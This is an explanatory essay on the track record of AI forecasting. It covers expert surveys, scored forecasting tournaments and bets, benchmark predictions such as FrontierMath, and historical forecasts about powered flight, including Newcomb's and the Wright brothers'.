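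The proof complicates the distinction between grind and insight. If machines can find new ideas, and they improve as companies spend more on computing, then more spending may produce some insights. It might then be easier than it was in 2012 to predict when the ideas still missing from machine intelligence will be found. But Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that mathematicians knew exactly which statement they had to prove, while nobody has a list of the discoveries that human-level machine intelligence still requires, or knows whether there are any.

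### What thousands of researchers expect

Survey organisers can at least choose whom to ask. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted such results and took his own poll in 2016. He asked the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence, meaning a machine much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

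Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. This overstated the result, because the "more than 25 years" group included anyone who expected it in 2042. Someone could give that answer and still agree with Müller and Bostrom's respondents, particularly since Etzioni had asked about a more difficult milestone. The poll did show that few leading researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was close, and none of the answers has been refuted so far.

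AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 took part.

The response rate was 15%, which Katja Grace, who led the surveys, defends in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as normal for a survey of this size. Still, people who reply to a survey can differ from those who don't. The organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract people with strong views about AI's dangers. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the final page. Women and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part. The second group expected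 machine intelligence sooner than average, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore the speed of adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The date they report is the year in which the average reaches 50%, not any one respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement.

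| Round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give the second round's result as 2059 because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported it as 37 years from 2022.

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026, by which time AI agents had improved so much that the answers were badly out of date. The survey's organisers also think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues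 it uses to find participants.

Between 2016 and 2024, this group's expected date moved from 2061 to 2042, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. So these surveys don't support the joke that AI is always the same distance away. If the wait had stayed at 45 years, the date would have slipped to 2069.

Almost all of that change came after 2022. Before then, researchers' predicted dates had, if anything, been moving later. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that people first contacted in 2019 gave a date of 2060, much the same as in 2016. But those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for all tasks moved 13 years closer in about a year.

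It is unclear what the respondents had learned in that year. Grace and colleagues also asked about specific feats, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a famous artist's. For the 32 feats that appeared in both rounds, the expected date moved only one year closer on average, and for 11 of them it moved further away. If respondents had worked out the final date from the steps leading to it, the dates for those steps and the final date should have moved by more similar amounts. They may instead have changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving, which could be a sensible response to ChatGPT.

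### The seventy-year gap

In the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. The table's two date columns should be nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to disregard it in both questions.

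The researchers say they don't know why the answers differed, but the questions weren't the same in ways that might matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

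A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The second method produced a wait twice as long. Grace and colleagues tried yet another approach by asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they had started working in it, and extending that rate. The same survey therefore gives five quite different answers:

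| How the researchers obtained the forecast in 2023 | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supply the year | 17 years | 2040 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own area, extended | 19 years | 2042 |
| Every task, both versions combined | 24 years | 2047 |
| Every task, respondents supply the probability | 34 years | 2057 |
| Every occupation | 93 years | 2116 |

A writer can accurately quote the survey to show that experts think AI is near (2040) or far off (2116). This suggests that most researchers have no firm date in mind and construct one when asked. In the *FAQ*, Grace also calls the forecasts rough estimates, but she argues that they are still better than the unstated guesses governments would otherwise act on.

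The changes between survey rounds are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly constant. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier. Whatever makes people give late dates for occupations presumably affected both rounds, so it can't explain the shift.

### How much depends on who is asked

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, invited people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the participants' median year for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. This is an easier target than AI Impacts' "every task" because it leaves out physical work, but people who volunteer to forecast AI are also more likely than most to expect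 major advances in AI.

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at their own company, Anthropic, the same questions. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

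It is hard to know how much weight to give the staff's answers. The staff work with the most advanced models every day, and a programmer's job is easier to automate than a nurse's, so their answers about their own work may well be accurate. But people who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to join an AI company, and its employees have a financial interest in its success.

### A panel that answers every month

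A single survey can't show whether its respondents are good at forecasting. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to fix this with a panel known as LEAP. Its 339 experts, from industry, universities and elsewhere, answer new questions every month. So do members of the public and superforecasters (people picked for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Most questions concern definite events, so the institute can later check who was right.

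The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. For this round, AGI meant an AI system on sale that met two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who ranks above 90% of their peers.
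- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only within the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation combines medians that may come from different people, but the true median year is clearly later than 2050.

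The institute also asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success, which is always shorter than the one at 50%. When the survey opened, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public expected 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was close to the experts'.

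The experts expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months. That means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had found for 2019 to early 2025. Extending that trend was reasonable, but progress had become faster. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November for the 50% horizon, it would reach about seven and a half hours by the end of the year and pass eight hours early in 2027. The median expert had given an even chance of passing eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

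The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar result in an earlier round. The median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a coding benchmark by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Mathematics provides a third case. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Sarma and colleagues note that the answers varied widely, with a quarter of the experts at 81% and another quarter at 30%. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, mentions the announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. Another, the Riemann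 hypothesis, followed in November. Both results favour the more confident experts.

The panel seems to respond to such surprises. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest for nine months in which AI improved so quickly, and about three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

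### What the panel's questions mean

LEAP's best-known result from 2025 was misreported. The panellists had read accounts of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the original report said that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panellists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came.

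A share of votes is not a probability, since someone can be almost certain that a candidate will win and still expect that candidate to get only 55% of the vote. Asking which description would win the panel's vote would also have been different from asking what would happen, because the panel could be wrong. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, a 90% chance that the panel would recognise it, and a 20% chance that the panel would wrongly report it if progress had been slower. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Reporting 36% as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by more than half.

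At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so we can't tell what the 23% measures. The institute corrected its report. Its team defended the format by arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count a panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked people directly what they believed, as titotal suggested.

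Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed a problem with the question, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher by 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no suitable option, and calling such a future "slow" may have led others to raise their estimates.

The 2026 question about AGI is better because it asks for a probability and defines AGI in detail. But it still depends on a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which might happen years after the first system meets the definition. Experts already disagree about whether AGI is here. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a looser definition of AGI as a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai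 mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such a machine already existed, while 52% said building one would take a fundamental discovery.

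## How accurate are forecasts that were given as numbers and scored?

The LEAP panel's monthly questions follow several earlier attempts, starting in 2021, to collect numerical forecasts of AI progress and score them once the outcomes were known.

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to score a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 8% scores (1 − 0.08)², or about 0.85, if the event happens, and 0.08², or 0.0064, if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

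Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 8% and says so has an expected score of 0.08 × 0.8464 + 0.92 × 0.0064, or about 0.074. Rounding down to 0% raises it to 0.08, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25. An average over many questions is informative, though one bad score proves little.

### Contest mathematics from 2021 to 2023

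In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. One question was about MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests. The best AI at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected that to rise to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, a result they had considered very unlikely, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*.

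The same forecasters had predicted that AI would score just over 50% on MATH in June 2025. Their optimism had surprised Steinhardt, but AI reached that score three years early. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which partly explains the miss. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%.

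The forecasters were also unlucky in the timing of a single paper. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If the paper had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and the June 2023 result, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of his range. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he suggests that experts do better when they write down a number with something at stake than when they talk casually. He also says there may be a selection effect, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right.

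### The Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

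| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Good forecasters should guess too low about as often as too high, but AI beat expectations on all four questions. The four mistakes were related, though, because better language models raised all the scores together. Underestimating those models was enough to get every question wrong.

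The largest surprise came from the Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. An AI did so in July 2025. Counting from 2022, superforecasters had expected a wait of 13 years and experts a wait of eight, but it took three. The superforecasters overestimated the wait by a factor of about four, similar to the factor of about five by which Coulom and Hut had overestimated the wait for Go.

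The experts came closer on AI, perhaps partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. That optimism made them less accurate on climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

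Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, however, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

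Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel out. The errors on AI couldn't cancel because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

People have also forecast when AI will predict events as well as superforecasters do. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) still puts the best human forecasters ahead. Cowen's forecast already looks much better than Silver's.

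### Two forecasters and one medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, had disagreed for years about how suddenly it would improve. In late 2021 they looked for a question that would separate their views before it was too late to matter, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of this happening between 2022 and 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%.

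If those limits are taken as their forecasts, Christiano scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky 0.71, where lower is better. The tournament's experts scored 0.84 and its superforecasters 0.95. Even Yudkowsky, who did best, thought gold was unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have scored much better than any of them.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should shift a reader's trust between him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold was twice as likely as Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. After readers objected, Christiano agreed that a smaller shift would be reasonable, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

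Whether a forecast came true also depended on its exact terms. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether the 2025 result met all the conditions of the original challenge, though AI systems plainly had the ability by then. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, because he thought a lucky set of easier problems could be enough for a medal. In 2025 the AI systems that reached gold level all failed problem 6, usually the hardest. A year later several systems got full marks.

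### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 to forecast the coming year. Its 421 respondents were mostly followers of the site. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The AI Futures Project's median year of 2030 comes from this survey, in which 90% of respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The definition that Epoch AI quotes covers every task, so it seems to include physical work.

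Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
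| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and so were the stated uncertainties. Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

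The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from afterwards was around 10% too high. The median of the two groups combined was 40%.

The respondents' revenue forecasts were the furthest off, although they were among the most enthusiastic forecasters. The starting figure they saw was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even with the correct figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

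The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give a novice useful help with such weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, roughly the same as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for each.

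### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third in the AI Digest survey, published a new set of predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was then 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and about 40 hours.

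In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March Cotra had publicly given up on her forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that it was no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

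Cotra's correction may have been less accurate than her original forecast. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to her original median. We can't be sure, because METR used new and harder tasks, while Cotra's revised guess of 100 hours was for tasks like the old ones. Her arithmetic was reasonable, since doubling every 3.6 months would turn 12 hours in February into about 82 in December. But starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for the February model, would give only 36. Cotra had put a lot of weight on one startling new result, as had the people who overshot on FrontierMath after o3.

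Cotra had also named five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five harder ones that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each case. In August she went through all ten in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

- AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, both in her "probably" group. A simple story game was probably within reach too.
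- A coherent four-minute video seemed likely by December. She could find no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish.
- A wedding for 100 guests was still far out of reach, as were top-level play in a complicated new card game and a really good story game. A festival-quality short film looked possible by December.
- She had doubted that an AI could write a paper for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. AI had now settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers told her it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper alone.

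Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. She noted that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI. Her verdicts required judgement and relied heavily on help from two AI models, so they are less firm than a benchmark score.

Some of her predictions concerned much larger changes. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this was rather high, but she kept it in her correction. She has said that passing the smaller milestones early shouldn't automatically raise the estimate.

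### The test that was supposed to last

Epoch AI added a fourth tier of difficulty to the FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. Mathematicians had spent weeks on some of the problems, and Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private.

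Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

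There are two reasons to be suspicious of this rise, but neither explains much of it. One is that the test changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A model can't get full marks on a test with wrong answers in its key, so the early scores were probably too low. But even if the first three solutions were all to sound problems, they would cover only about 10% of the 31 problems that were left unchanged.

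OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems. If that had inflated its models' scores, they should have done better on those 28 than on the other 20. Instead, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the other 20.

A low starting score is therefore a poor guide to how long a test will last. Epoch AI now has a harder test, made of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. AI has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%. Tier 4 began with similar scores, but nobody knows whether all of these conjectures can feasibly be proved or disproved.

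### Does accuracy over one year carry over to arrival dates?

The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median year for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. The AI Futures Project said these results would "naively" suggest that it is on track for that year. The word "naively" is needed because respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well. On the survey's scale, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, people with dates up to 2030 averaged −0.014 and people with later dates averaged +0.059. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

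If one person expects human-level machine intelligence in 2030 and another in 2060, and both gave this year's benchmark result a 30% chance, the result gives us no reason to prefer either date. On average, the people with early dates did expect higher scores, but much of the disagreement is about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level machine intelligence is several decades away. Someone like Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the benchmarks measure only a small part of what a job requires.

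The Persuasion Tournament supports the same conclusion. The institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the dangers humanity faces by 2100, including AI. All the correlations were close to zero, so the accurate forecasters had no shared view of the long run that others could adopt.

A wrong short-term forecast counts against a long-term one that depends on it. Someone who put human-level machine intelligence after 2050 because they expected Olympiad gold in 2035 has lost that reason and ought to move the date. The Olympiad result matters very little if they chose the year because robots are clumsy or because companies reorganise slowly.

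The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on one philosopher's statement is unusual, but anyone can check the result. If Bostrom has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

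## How were flight, atomic energy, spaceflight and fusion judged in advance?

People who argue about AI often cite forecasts about older technologies, which have had time to prove right or wrong. Prominent people dismissed aeroplanes, atomic power and space rockets a few decades, and sometimes only weeks, before engineers built them. With fusion, the optimists were wrong. In 1955 a leading physicist predicted it within twenty years, but no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid in 2026. Several famous quotations changed as people repeated them, and some of the originals were more careful.

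### Flight

The most detailed case against aeroplanes came from the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of his day. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), reasoned from the way weight and wing area grow with size:

1. Build two flying machines to the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension.
2. The larger one weighs 2³ = 8 times as much.
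3. Its wings have only 2² = 4 times the area, so the air supports only four times as much weight.
4. Each enlargement therefore makes the machine worse at carrying things, and the smallest possible machine will fly first.

By this reasoning, a model that can lift three times its own weight could lift only one and a half times its weight if doubled in size, and could barely lift itself if tripled. Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

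The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the double-sized machine can make up the loss by flying 41% faster. In the flying-machine chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), which he took mainly from an article of October 1903, Newcomb granted that a slightly tilted plane could bear any weight if it moved fast enough. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a designer could get around the law by changing the design instead of enlarging it. After those concessions, the law showed only that large machines were harder to build than small ones.

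Newcomb also overlooked flights that others had already made. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile in 1896. Newcomb asked how a pilot could stop without falling "a dead mass", and he thought any engine failure would be fatal. But the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 flights without an engine before a crash killed him in 1896.

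Newcomb was wrong that a flying machine needed a new metal, because its strength could come from its structure. He wanted a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Orville and Wilbur Wright instead braced two cloth-covered wings with struts and wires, much as engineers brace a bridge. They used spruce, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed when Newcomb wrote. Newcomb had considered only steam and electricity as sources of power.

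People usually quote Newcomb's sentence about a machine in which "men shall fly long distances", but they often leave out the distance. The Wrights' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, which did not refute him, though their 24-mile flight in October 1905 arguably did. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, written after Harry Atwood made that journey in stages in 1911, recalled that Newcomb had called the flying machine a mechanical absurdity. In fact, he had allowed that a discovery might carry people between continents faster than a bird. He also thought a huge airship was a better prospect than an aeroplane, and German airships did carry passengers across the Atlantic in the 1930s.

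Both Newcomb's argument and his conclusion failed, because people flew long distances with known materials and engines. He had called his case as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be, and compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had tried in vain to do for thousands of years. But mathematicians had proved that squaring the circle was impossible, while Newcomb had only listed difficulties with flight.

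The *New York Times* made its famous prediction about flight in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River. The writer supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make a good flyer out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. Because a machine, unlike a bird, doesn't try to fly, the writer multiplied both figures by a thousand, without explaining the choice of multiplier, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might build one that flew in "from one million to ten million years".

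The writer mocked the project throughout, joking that Langley's pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm at high altitude, so nobody should treat the millions of years as a considered estimate. One transcription refers to the weight and strength of "organic materials", while News/Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) has "inorganic", which makes more sense for a machine. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial was published. According to ForexLive, a financial news site, Orville wrote in his diary on the day of the editorial that they had started assembling their machine.

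Langley's second attempt failed on 8 December. Two days later the newspaper advised him to stop wasting his time and money on airships, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts. The advice was reasonable for Langley's machine, which had now crashed twice, but it was a poor guide to flight in general, because the Wrights had a different design and had practised controlling it in hundreds of glides. Langley had also misjudged his own role. After his models flew, he wrote in an article reprinted by the Library of America (2013) that he had brought to a close "the portion of the work which seemed to be specially mine", but he then spent years on the full-sized machine that failed.

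Wilbur Wright had been nearly as pessimistic as Newcomb. In August 1901 the brothers left their test site in North Carolina with a glider that produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted men would fly one day, but not "within our lifetime". *Not within a Thousand Years* contrasts this with Orville's recollection, in which the prediction was a thousand years. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur said in a speech in Paris in November 1908 that he had told his brother men would not fly for fifty years. Fifty years fits Wilbur's written account, since he would have been 84 in 1951.

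Wilbur expected to wait fifty years but waited a little over two, an overestimate by a factor of about twenty. The main obstacle turned out to be bad data. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes in about two months. They found serious errors in the published air pressure tables they had relied on, and their next glider was roughly twice as efficient as any before it. Wilbur knew more about gliding than almost anyone alive, but in August he couldn't have known that two months of measurements would remove the obstacle.

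Wilbur Wright told his Paris audience that the mistake had made him give up prediction, but in January of the same year he had stood by a forecast in a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute. The forecast was that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted with some satisfaction that three leading figures in French aviation had promised to surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years had since passed. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris twelve days after the letter, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. The French predictions had been much too early. Wilbur's estimate looks too long, although French builders had learned from reports of the Wrights' gliders, so their work was not fully independent.

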